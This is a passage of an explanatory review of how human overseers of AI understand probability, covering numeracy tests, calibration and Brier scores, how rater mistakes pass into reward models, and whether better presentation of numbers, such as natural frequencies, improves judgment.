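# How Well Human Overseers of AI Understand Probability, and Whether It Affects Their Judgments

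## What overseers are asked to judge and how understanding of probability is measured

Overseers are people whose judgment developers use to train, test or approve AI systems. They may rate a system's answers, search for its failures or approve it for release. Much of what they judge involves probability, and people differ widely in how well they handle probabilities. Psychologists have measured those differences for decades, mostly with medical and consumer decisions in mind. Researchers have asked only more recently whether the differences affect the oversight of AI, and there is little direct evidence. The tests of numerical skill come from general psychology, the population figures from surveys of adult education, and the rules for scoring forecasts from meteorology and statistics.

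Three tasks illustrate how overseers' judgments can depend on probability. The first is rating, in which an overseer, called a rater, scores or compares model outputs. Suppose a user has asked when the bridge in a small town opened. One answer states 1931 flatly, and the other gives 1931 with a hedge, which is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". The rater has to pick the better answer and may be unable to look up the date. The hedge is unhelpful if the model gets nearly all such dates right, but the flat answer misleads people if the model gets six in ten right. The rater therefore needs some sense of that proportion to choose well.

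A judge, meaning the person or model that decides which answer is right in an oversight experiment, may have to evaluate a forecast. Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing parliament by June. If the bill fails, the forecast may still have been good, since we should expect three in ten events forecast at 70% not to happen. People also misunderstand what such a number means. In *Measuring Risk Literacy*, Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) asked people whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is correct, rain over 30% of the region, or rain for 30% of the time.

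The third task is red-teaming, in which an overseer searches for failures in a model before or after release. Suppose one of 500 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model succeeds. That is a rate of 0.2%, which at a million such attempts a day comes to 2,000 failures. Misplacing the decimal point by one place would change that figure to 200 or 20,000. The red-teamer also has to specify whether the rate is per prompt, conversation, user or day. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, give a medical example of the same ambiguity. A doctor who warns of a 30 to 50% chance of sexual problems on an antidepressant means that 30 to 50% of patients have them, but a patient may expect problems in 30 to 50% of his own sexual encounters.

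### How ratings reach a model

A rater's choice between two answers matters beyond those answers because developers train on it. They collect many such comparisons and use them to build a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. The usual method assumes that the gap between two scores fixes how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

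Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of about 0.85 gives 70%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They also use ratings from other models and tasks with answers a computer can check.

Mistakes that differ from rater to rater mostly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns a mistake that most raters share as if it were quality. So the harm that poor understanding of probability could do depends a good deal on whether it causes varied errors or pushes most raters' judgments in the same direction.

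### Numeracy and its tests

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially proportions and probabilities, and researchers measure it with short tests. Schwartz and colleagues introduced a three-question test in 1997 that takes about a minute. Test-takers give the expected number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin (500), the number of winners among 1,000 lottery players when 1% win (10), and the percentage of sweepstakes tickets that win a car when 1 in 1,000 does (0.1%).

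Koo, Brackett and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of numeracy on understanding of prostate cancer risk reduction*, gave the three questions to 200 men at an American clinic, nearly 60% of them college graduates. Half could not convert the sweepstakes odds of 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. Their wrong answers were split among 0.001%, 0.01% and 1%. The first is the result of dividing 1 by 1,000 but forgetting to multiply by 100. Health professionals did better in *Talking about Risk, UncertaintieS of Testing IN Genetics (TRUSTING)*, an evaluation of a training course for clinicians, where 36 of 53 participants, nearly all of them senior, could convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage.

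Highly educated people's scores cluster near the top of the older tests, so Cokely and colleagues built the Berlin Numeracy Test, using a sample of 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former university students. It has four questions, and the best known is about a choir. A town has 1,000 inhabitants, and 500 of them sing in the choir. Of those 500, 100 are men. Of the 500 inhabitants outside the choir, 300 are men. What is the probability that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir?

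The person is drawn from the 400 men, of whom 100 are in the choir and 300 are not, so the answer is 100/400, or 25%. Someone who divides by the 500 choir members instead gets 20%, which is the probability that a choir member is a man. An overseer could easily make the same kind of mistake by confusing the share of a model's wrong answers that are hedged with the share of its hedged answers that are wrong.

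Another of the four questions adds a base rate, which is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. In a forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom is poisonous with probability 20%, and any other mushroom with probability 5%. The task is to find the chance that a poisonous mushroom is red. Poisonous red mushrooms make up 20% of 20%, or 4%, of all the mushrooms, and poisonous mushrooms of other colours make up 5% of 80%, which is also 4%. The answer is therefore 50%, because red mushrooms are four times as likely to be poisonous as the others but only a quarter as common.

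Researchers can give all four Berlin questions or use a computer to select two or three, with a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. For broader groups, Cokely and colleagues advise adding the Schwartz questions. Among workers recruited online, scores clustered at the bottom of the scale on the Berlin test alone and at the top on the Schwartz questions alone, but the sum of the two was spread evenly around the middle. The combined test, scored from 0 to 7, is still in use, for instance in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*.

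A test with so few questions measures numeracy only coarsely. The four-question version had an internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to its items correlate, of 0.59, below the 0.7 that psychologists usually want. Random error in the scores tends to make a real link between numeracy and another skill look weaker than it is, so a small study that finds no link may have missed a real one.

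### Self-ratings, test scores and intelligence

Some studies ask people to rate their own ability with numbers instead of testing it. An objective test has right answers, such as whether 2 in 20 or 3 in 40 is the better chance (an example from *Heuristics and biases*). Self-ratings are quicker and less unpleasant to collect, and they correlate with test scores, but they cannot replace them. Cokely and colleagues describe earlier research on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, in which workers' self-ratings averaged 67% of the maximum, much like those of people recruited at a university hospital. When Cokely and colleagues gave the Berlin test to 1,612 Mechanical Turk workers, 49% scored in the bottom quarter, as defined by educated test-takers, and 13% in the top quarter. The comparison does not prove that the workers overrated themselves, because the two results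 come from different workers and different scales, but it does show how different a group can look on the two kinds of measure.

Numeracy tests overlap with intelligence tests, but the Berlin test predicted people's understanding of risk even after allowing for intelligence. In the Berlin sample, scores on the four-question test correlated at 0.53 with a standard test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar patterns, so the two shared a little over a quarter of their variance. Cokely and colleagues then compared how well the two tests predicted people's understanding of everyday information about risk, such as claims for a toothpaste or the benefit of a cancer screening. The bottom quarter on the Berlin test got 66% of these questions right and the top quarter 84%. Someone one standard deviation higher on the Berlin test scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on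 the risk questions, or 0.31 after allowing for fluid intelligence. The intelligence test added almost nothing to the prediction once the Berlin score was included.

One rival, the cognitive reflection test, did better. It consists of three arithmetic puzzles meant to detect impulsive answers, and controlling for it cut the Berlin test's figure to 0.23. Numeracy tests may therefore partly measure a habit of slowing down and checking. Cokely and colleagues lean towards this interpretation. They cite an earlier experiment in which more numerate people chose better between gambles because they thought about them longer and in more ways, with little sign that they were calculating expected values. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* also cites earlier research in which numeracy explained differences that education and general intelligence did not.

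Numeracy, as described so far, is the ability to understand numbers that somebody else supplies. An overseer also has to estimate probabilities, revise them and judge the estimates of others. Numeracy and these skills together can be called probabilistic competence. No seven-question test covers all of it, and researchers have built separate tests for forecasting skill.

### How common low numeracy is

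The best population figures come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs about every ten years. The latest round tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 25% of adults on average scored at or below Level 1 in numeracy, the two lowest of six bands. The share ranged from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. People at Level 1 can work with common fractions and percentages when the numbers are in plain view and one or two steps are enough. About 14% of adults reached the top two bands, and 1.7% reached the highest, where the OECD expects people to grasp statistical concepts and tell whether data support a claim.

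The United States did worse than average in numeracy. *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), a release from the federal education statistics agency, NCES, reports that 34% of U.S. adults scored at or below Level 1, up from 29% in 2017. It also reports that the gap between the most and least numerate adults was wider in the United States than in any other participating country. A later OECD report, *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, gives an international figure of 31%, but this counts adults who are weak in either literacy or numeracy.

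None of these surveys focused on people who oversee AI. Raters and red-teamers are not a random sample of the population, and a company that hires graduates or specialists will have fewer people at Level 1. It is less clear how much hiring by education solves the problem. Friederichs, Birkenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students*, gave a multiple-choice Berlin test to 84 German family doctors with an average of 26 years in practice. The doctors averaged 2.33 out of 4, almost the same as the third-year medical students' average of 2.34.

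The doctors also worked through a breast cancer screening case, in which they had to use the base rate of the disease and the accuracy of the test to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. This has the same structure as the mushroom problem. The correct answer was 9.2%, but 71.6% of the doctors gave a figure above 80%. Those who got it right had averaged 3.00 on the Berlin test, against 2.11 for the rest, so the Berlin test did measure something relevant to their work. Only about one in ten of the doctors contacted returned a complete questionnaire. Friederichs and colleagues suspect that doctors who felt confident with numbers were more likely to reply, in which case doctors in general would do worse than this sample.

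### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Numeracy is a trait of a person, while three other measures describe a set of forecasts, whether a person or a model produced them. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts, and lower is better.

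Take two forecasters and the same four events, two of which happen.

| Event | Outcome | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 50% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 2 | did not happen | 50% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 3 | happened | 50% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 4 | did not happen | 50% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Brier score | | | 0.25 | | 0.0625 |

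A is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events given 50% took place. A is also useless to anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. B is less well calibrated, since everything B put at 75% happened and nothing B put at 25% did. B's forecasts nonetheless separate the two kinds of event without a mistake, and B's Brier score is a quarter of A's. (Four events are far too few to assess a real forecaster; they only keep the sums short.)

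Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, set out why the scores come apart. Sort the forecasts into bins, one for each probability the forecaster used. The calibration score is the average squared distance between each bin's label and the share of its events that happened. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes within the bins, and it is low when each bin holds events that turned out alike. The two add up exactly to the Brier score:

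Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

For A the sum is 0 + 0.25, and for B it is 0.0625 + 0. B's error is easy to correct afterwards by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%, but relabelling can't correct A's, because A put every event in the same bin. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, and so without knowing anything about weather. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

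If 70% of bills pass, a model that forecasts 70% for every bill will be well calibrated, but it gives the judge with the 70% forecast no information beyond the base rate. A record of good calibration is a reason to take the model's numbers at face value, but it isn't evidence that the model can distinguish bills that are more likely to pass from those that are less likely to.

In the bridge example, suppose the model gets six in ten such dates right. The flat answer counts as a forecast of 100%, and a well-judged hedge as one of 60%. Lower scores are better. Over ten questions, the flat answer scores 0 six times and 1 four times, an average of 0.40, while the hedged answer scores 0.16 six times and 0.36 four times, an average of 0.24. But the flat answer is closer on six of the ten questions, so a rater who looks up every date and votes for the closer answer will mostly vote for it. A reward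 model trained on those votes would score the flat answer about 0.4 higher than the hedged one. The rater has made no arithmetic error, but the votes record only which answer was closer and omit the size of the errors, which matters here.

Published Brier scores come on two scales. Many papers use the formula above, which gives scores from 0 to 1. Others use the original definition, which also adds the squared gap for the event not happening. This doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. A score of 0.3 is worse than that on the first scale but much better on the second, so readers need to know which scale a paper uses to interpret its scores.

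### Four views of how much it matters

Researchers who accept all these measurements can still disagree about what they imply for AI oversight. On the skill view, overseers who understand probability poorly judge AI systems worse, which limits how good oversight can be. On the presentation view, most mistakes come from how the numbers are presented, so a clearer format would help more than a more numerate overseer would. On the preference view, people reward answers they like or trust, especially confident ones, whether or not they could have done the calculations. On the group or procedure view, averaging many judgments, following a set method and using machine help can make up for what any single overseer lacks.

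## The view that an overseer's skill limits oversight

The skill view draws on the work of decision psychologists such as Edward Cokely, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Ellen Peters, who study why some people judge uncertain matters better than others. They hold that statistical numeracy predicts good judgment in many domains and is one of its best predictors. Their evidence comes from general psychology, mostly from studies of medical and financial decisions and laboratory tasks, so applying it to people who oversee AI is an inference.

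The breadth of the findings is the best argument for that inference. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* cites research in which numerate people sought care sooner during a heart attack, interpreted medical information more accurately and believed fewer folk myths about science. If a few numeracy questions predict how people behave in a medical emergency, they could plausibly also predict how well a rater judges a hedged answer.

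Cokely and his co-authors explain this breadth with Skilled Decision Theory. According to the theory, numerate people think more about information on risk and so gain a more accurate understanding of the subjects they deal with. They can then decide by rules of thumb, with little arithmetic.

### How numeracy could improve judgment

The simplest way low skill could limit oversight is that the overseer misunderstands the numbers. In *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples*, Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero (2014) tested people in the Netherlands, 3,990 recruited through a newspaper article about statistics and 1,418 through a national numeracy survey. Participants read about a fictional trial in which 80 of 800 heart attack patients died without a drug and 16 of 100 died with it, and rated how helpful the drug was. The death rates are 10% without the drug and 16% with it, so the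 drug did not help, but someone who compares 80 deaths with 16 will think it saved lives. About a quarter of the newspaper readers got this wrong, and the less numerate did so more often. A red-teamer who compares 80 failures in 800 attempts on one model with 16 in 100 on another could make the same mistake.

Comprehension also matters in base-rate problems, like the mammogram case that most of the German doctors got wrong. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* reviews several studies in which numeracy predicted who solved such problems, whether the researchers gave the figures as percentages or counts of people.

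Numerate people may also pay more attention to numbers. Zilker's *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation* (2024) cites research in which they looked at numbers more. Less numerate people seem to rely more on the story around a number. Peters and her co-authors say that numerate people also have a more precise feeling for how good or bad a number is. An overseer without that feeling may think of failure rates of 0.2% and 0.02% as just "small".

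A third mechanism is longer deliberation. The Dutch studies provide weak direct evidence for this. Among the newspaper readers, numeracy correlated at only 0.07 with time spent on three financial choices, and in the survey group the link was not statistically significant. Ghazal and colleagues suspect that their measure, the time a web page stayed open, was too crude. Traczyk, Sobkow and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Numerate decision makers don't use more effortful strategies unless it pays* that numerate people may think harder only about choices that matter to them.

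Finally, more numerate people seem better at recognizing when they are wrong. Ghazal and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their judgment of the drug. Among the newspaper readers, 27% of the least numerate group were overconfident, compared with 8% of the most numerate; in the survey group, the figures were 29% and 16%. An overseer who suspects a mistake can check or ask a colleague. But these figures come from comparing two seven-point ratings on a single question. To measure calibration, researchers need many questions and confidence stated as a probability.

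### Nonlinear use of the probability scale

Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) began their study, *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, by proposing that less numerate people might be overconfident because they do not treat the probability scale as evenly spaced. In their theory, the difference between 99% and 100% feels large to these people, while that between 50% and 51% feels like almost nothing.

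The theory uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The model is then:

perceived log-odds = k × stated log-odds

People perceive stated probabilities accurately when k = 1, and as closer to 50% than they are when k is below 1. When k = 0.5, the formula halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds.

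Suppose a person with k = 0.5 gets 75% of a set of questions right and accurately senses how often they are right. When asked for a probability, this person looks for the one that feels like odds of 3 to 1. With k = 0.5, stated odds feel like their square root, so the person settles on odds of 9 to 1 and says 90%. Someone with k = 1 and the same knowledge would say 75%.

| Share of answers that are right | Stated if k = 1 | Stated if k = 0.75 | Stated if k = 0.5 |
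|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 69% |
| 75% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is widest in the middle of the range and closes at both ends, so a graph of one against the other would be curved. This curve is a testable prediction of the theory, in addition to overconfidence itself. The theory also implies that a person can be overconfident without being vain or ignorant, just by using the numbers differently.

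### The Swedish study

Winman and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people aged 20 to 60 in and around Uppsala, leaving out areas where many students live. Of these, 332 replied and 213 took part. Women were overrepresented, at 62%, but education and income were close to the national figures.

Participants judged 100 statements about geography, such as that France has a larger area than Costa Rica. Half were true. After each answer they gave their confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researchers drew the statements at random from a database of countries, because a quiz full of trick questions can make almost anyone look overconfident. They measured numeracy by averaging scores from an older eleven-question test, the Berlin test and a self-rating.

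On average, people got 67% of the statements right and stated 70% confidence, so they were overconfident by only 3 percentage points. If the nonlinear scale caused all of that, the typical k would be around 0.8, a much milder nonlinearity than in the example, where k was 0.5. The less numerate half accounted for the overconfidence. Both of the lower quarters on numeracy were reliably overconfident, while overconfidence in the upper two quarters did not differ reliably from zero.

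The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations each measure changes for each standard deviation increase in numeracy, after allowing for gender, age, fluid intelligence and (except for conjunction errors) the number of correct answers.

| Measure | Correlation with numeracy | Effect after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Calibration error | −0.33 | −0.26 |
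| Discrimination between right and wrong answers | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Error from a nonlinear calibration curve | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| Conjunction errors | −0.21 | −0.26 |

The link with nonlinearity is the strongest after controls, as the theory predicts, but the support is indirect because Winman and colleagues did not estimate k for each person. They also expected people with a poor basic sense of quantity to be overconfident. They tested this sense by flashing blue and yellow dots on a screen and asking which colour had more, but performance was unrelated to calibration. If less numerate people do use the scale unevenly, it is probably because of what they have learned about numbers rather than how they perceive quantities.

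The use of self-rated numeracy is another possible weakness, because people who feel good at maths may report more confidence. *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* found that self-rated numeracy predicted confidence but not overconfidence, so this is unlikely to explain the result.

Numerate people's better self-knowledge also had limits. After the quiz, Winman and colleagues asked participants how many of the 100 statements they had judged correctly. The average guess was 51, little better than chance, but the true average was 67. Numeracy made no significant difference. A rater could likewise have the right level of confidence in each comparison and still misjudge their overall error rate.

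Numeracy helped much less with combining probabilities. Participants also judged 50 statements that joined two of the earlier ones with "and", such as "France has more inhabitants than Peru and Sweden has more than Estonia". Such a statement cannot be more probable than either of its parts, and rating it as more probable is called a conjunction error. Participants made this error in half of the cases on average. More numerate participants made it slightly less often, but the rate was high in every numeracy quartile.

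One explanation is that people average the two probabilities when they should multiply them. If two independent claims have probabilities of 80% and 40%, the probability that both are true is 32%, but the average is 60%, which is higher than the probability of the less likely claim alone. An overseer also has to multiply probabilities when reviewing a plan that needs several independent steps to succeed. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has only a 59% chance.

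A person can be well calibrated on single claims and poor at combining them. *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, by Erceg, Galić and Bubić, reports a similar pattern across a wider set of tasks. It found some evidence for a general factor behind performance, mostly explained by numeracy and open-minded thinking. But the factor was weak, so success on one kind of problem is a poor guide to success on another.

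### Choosing between safe and risky options

Zilker looked more closely at what numerate people do while they decide. She reanalysed an experiment in which 80 people in Berlin, aged 18 to 39, each made 100 choices between a certain payment and a gamble while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. For example, a person might choose between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. The gamble's expected value, its average payment over many plays, is 0.8 × $4 = $3.20, which is more than the certain $3. Zilker counted a choice as good if the person took the option with the higher expected value.

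Numeracy had a clear effect only when the gamble was better. People chose the certain payment 95% of the time when it was the better option, but chose the gamble only 48% of the time when that was better. For the problems where the gamble was better, Zilker's estimates imply that a person one standard deviation above average in numeracy would choose it about 54% of the time, and a person one standard deviation below average about 41%. Most people leaned towards the certain payment, so they usually chose correctly in the half of the problems where it was better, whatever their numeracy.

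To explain the difference, Zilker used a model in which people gather evidence for each option until they have enough to choose. While they look at one option, evidence for the other counts for less. In the problems where the gamble was better, numerate people gathered more evidence before choosing and gave more weight to evidence for the option they weren't looking at. They also looked slightly more at the better option.

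Zilker concludes that these mechanisms account for almost all of the effect of numeracy. That fits the results across all the problems, where the estimated effect fell from 0.18 to 0.05 after allowing for the amount of evidence and the discounting. But in the problems where numeracy mattered, it fell from 0.27 to 0.13, so about half remained. Some of the fit is also unsurprising, because Zilker estimated both quantities partly from the choices they were then used to explain.

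### What remains after intelligence, education and effort

More numerate people also tend to be more intelligent and better educated, and they may try harder in experiments. In the Swedish study, numeracy correlated at 0.46 with fluid intelligence, and among the Dutch newspaper readers it correlated at 0.21 with education. If those traits explain the differences in judgment, numeracy is only a marker for them. The main studies deal with different parts of this problem.

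| Study | Outcome | Allows for | Does not allow for | Remaining effect of numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winman and colleagues | Calibration error | Fluid intelligence, age, gender, number right | Education | −0.26 |
| Ghazal and colleagues | Financial and medical judgments | Education, age, gender | Intelligence | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Cokely and colleagues | Understanding of everyday risks | Fluid intelligence | Education, though most participants were current or former students | 0.31 |
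| Zilker | Choice of the better gamble | Neither | Intelligence, education | Not comparable |

None of these studies controls for intelligence and education together, but the effect remains after controlling for either one. In other research, *Multiple numeric competencies predict decision outcomes beyond fluid intelligence and cognitive reflection* (Sobkow, Olszewska and Traczyk, 2020) found that several numerical skills predicted decision outcomes beyond intelligence, but people who rated their own numerical ability highly reported more bad outcomes. *Numeracy, logical reasoning and real-world decision making* (2025) also found links that remained after controlling for general cognitive ability, but they were small.

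Whether numeracy appears to have a separate effect also depends on the test used to measure it. In Cokely and colleagues' Berlin sample, the older three-question test predicted people's understanding of everyday risks with a coefficient of 0.20. This fell to 0.14 after controlling for fluid intelligence, and to 0.09, which was not statistically significant, after controlling for the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Research that relied on the older tests is therefore weaker evidence for a separate effect.

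Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the cognitive reflection test. Sinayev and Peters, in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer from the ability to calculate the right one, and concluded that calculation explained why the test predicts good decisions. Pennycook and Ross (2016) disputed this in a commentary of the same title. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, found that largely the same traits account for scores on this test and the Berlin test, although the Berlin questions are not designed to have tempting wrong answers. If the two tests measure mostly the same thing, controlling for one removes part of the skill the other is meant to measure.

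Effort is harder to separate from numeracy. Careless participants do badly on numeracy questions and on everything else, which can produce a correlation even if skill has no effect. In a student sample from one of the two experiments in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, 67% of participants failed an attention check. But in Cokely and colleagues' sample, Berlin scores had almost no correlation with self-reported persistence (−0.07) or motivation to achieve (0.00), so the test does not seem to measure general diligence.

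Longer deliberation may also be part of how numeracy improves judgment, in which case controlling for effort would hide a real benefit. A developer who only wants to select good raters may not care which explanation is right, but it matters a great deal to one who hopes to improve raters by teaching them arithmetic.

Numeracy has a modest effect. Ghazal and colleagues put its typical independent effect at 0.19, which they compare to the effect of ibuprofen on pain. With an effect of that size and bell-shaped scores, a person one standard deviation above average in numeracy would, about 61% of the time, do better on such a task than a person of the same age, gender and education who is one standard deviation below average. Ghazal and colleagues expect larger effects in less educated groups, where numeracy varies more.

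### From laboratory tasks to AI oversight

The participants in these studies assessed their own knowledge or chose between gambles, whereas a rater judges someone else's writing, which often contains no numbers. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* extends the claim to people who interpret numerical output from automated tools, but supports it with research on medical and financial decisions. It is therefore unclear how much numeracy helps a rater judge ordinary prose.

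The best available comparison is the research on science news. In two experiments, 200 and 342 American students read news reports of correlations, for instance between watching television and dementia, and said whether each report claimed that one thing caused the other. In the first experiment, numeracy correlated at −0.08 with misreading the reports, which was not statistically significant. In the second, it correlated at −0.12 with overconfidence about them. Numeracy had almost no correlation with whether students would act on the news or recommend that others do so. More numerate students scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning, and students who scored higher on that test misread the reports less. The researchers argue that small advantages add up over many articles. The same could be true of a rater who compares thousands of answers, but an advantage this small would be hard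 to detect in a short trial.

### What the skill view predicts for raters

The log-odds model makes the most specific prediction. Suppose an AI model gives an answer that is right 75% of the time, and a rater with k = 0.5 has an accurate sense of how reliable it is. The rater sees the answer labelled "75% sure" in one version and "90% sure" in another. To this rater, 75% feels like 63% and 90% feels like 75%, so the rater will prefer the inflated label because it seems to match the answer's reliability. A reward model trained on such votes would favour overstated confidence. These mistakes would not cancel out across raters, since every rater with k below 1 errs in the same direction. A developer could test the prediction by showing raters of known numeracy pairs of answers that differ only in the stated probability, on questions where the AI model's true accuracy is known.

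The view also predicts that numeracy will matter most when the answer that looks better is actually worse, as in Zilker's experiment, where numeracy mattered only when the certain payment was the worse option. If nearly all the pairs of answers in a trial are easy to compare, numerate and less numerate raters will score about the same, and a developer could wrongly conclude that skill doesn't matter. Pay and time limits should matter too. If numerate people think harder only when the reward justifies the effort, a flat fee per comparison could remove much of their advantage. The prediction is least certain for politically charged questions, where, as *Motivated reasoning about climate change* notes, studies disagree about whether numeracy reduces bias.

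Even highly numerate raters will probably misjudge answers that combine several uncertain claims. Many of the most numerate Swedes still made conjunction errors, so such raters could prefer a detailed prediction to a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. The reward model would then learn to give higher scores to the extra detail.

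## The view that presentation matters more than skill

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known defender of the presentation view. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, he argues that people can follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, when information is presented in a form that suits them. If so, a developer who wants better oversight should examine the screens overseers use before testing the overseers. The evidence comes mostly from general psychology, much of it about medical tests, but several experiments have shown people an AI system's uncertainty in different forms.

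### A flagged output, worked out twice

Suppose a developer runs a monitor, a program that checks a model's outputs and flags those that look harmful. The monitor flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and 1% of all outputs are harmful. How likely is a flagged output to be harmful?

Bayes' rule gives the answer as follows, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful | flagged) = P(harmful) × P(flagged | harmful) / [P(harmful) × P(flagged | harmful) + P(harmless) × P(flagged | harmless)]

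= (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

In a set of 1,000 outputs, 10 are harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of them. It also flags 5% of the 990 harmless outputs, or about 50.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Of about 59 flags, 9 are right, which is again about 15%. An overseer who has the counts only needs to add 9 and 50, then divide 9 by the total. The 50 false alarms already reflect the number of harmless outputs, so the overseer doesn't have to account for the base rate separately. An overseer working from percentages has to remember to include it, and one who forgets may conclude that a flagged output is 90% likely to be harmful. Most of the German family doctors made a mistake of this size with the mammogram.

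Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They start from one group and divide it into smaller ones, as someone tallying cases would. If a dashboard reports that the monitor catches 90 of every 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 harmless ones, those counts are not natural frequencies. Each refers to its own group of 100, so the base rate is missing again. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, warn that converting natural frequencies to a standard scale in this way removes the simplification they provide.

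### How much counts and pictures help

Natural frequencies help a great deal, but from a low starting point. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which, on average, 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. Medical students did better in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, where the average share of correct answers over four tasks rose from 7% to 45%. On one task, it rose from 1% to 59%.

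Gigerenzer cites a still larger improvement. Of 160 gynaecologists, 21% could work out from probabilities what a positive mammogram meant, and 87% could after they learned to translate them into natural frequencies. The improvement reflects teaching as well as format, so it doesn't show what a better display alone would do.

Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of the people in the meta-analysis got the wrong answer. Weber and colleagues examined people's working and found that many had translated the counts back into probabilities, then made mistakes in the harder calculation. They suggest that people may stick to a method they know from school even when an easier one is available. An overseer used to percentages might do the same.

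Diagrams can help further. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compared text with tree diagrams, in which branches split the whole group into its parts. With probabilities, 6% of answers were correct from text and 22% from a tree. With natural frequencies, 42% were correct from text and 60% from a tree. The median time for a correct answer also fell, from about ten minutes with probabilities in text to about three minutes with a tree of natural frequencies, which would matter to an overseer with a long queue of flags.

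Psychologists agree more about whether natural frequencies help than about why. Gigerenzer's side holds that the human mind evolved to keep track of counts, because people and their ancestors met events one at a time. Their opponents hold that counts help only because they make it obvious which group is part of which. The reason matters when choosing a picture, because overlapping circles should work well if seeing the groups is enough, but rows of small icons, one per case, should work better if people need something to count.

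Brase tested this by changing the picture but not the numbers. Icons helped much more than circles, and circles with dots inside fell in between. Brase and Hill conclude that the evidence favours the evolutionary account, but they are proponents of it and rely heavily on Brase's own experiments. They also report that another team found no benefit from several kinds of picture. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, likewise describes mixed results. A developer therefore has good reason to give overseers counts, but should test any picture before relying on it.

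### Whether the less or the more numerate benefit

If presentation could make up for low numeracy, less numerate people should gain the most from a better format. Some early work on other kinds of judgment found that they did. The explanation was that numerate people convert numbers into whatever form they need, while less numerate people have to use the form they are given.

In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) found the opposite. They gave 342 college students problems like the one about the monitor, and natural frequencies helped mainly the students who scored high in numeracy. Chapman and Liu suggested that people need a certain level of numeracy to use even the easier format. This fits an earlier experiment with a test for a birth defect, in which natural frequencies helped obstetricians but not midwives, pregnant women or their partners.

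The result has not held up well. Hill and Brase used Chapman and Liu's own problems and found that natural frequencies helped people at all levels of numeracy about equally. More numerate people did better in both formats. Another team later found Chapman and Liu's pattern only when the problem's text was long and difficult.

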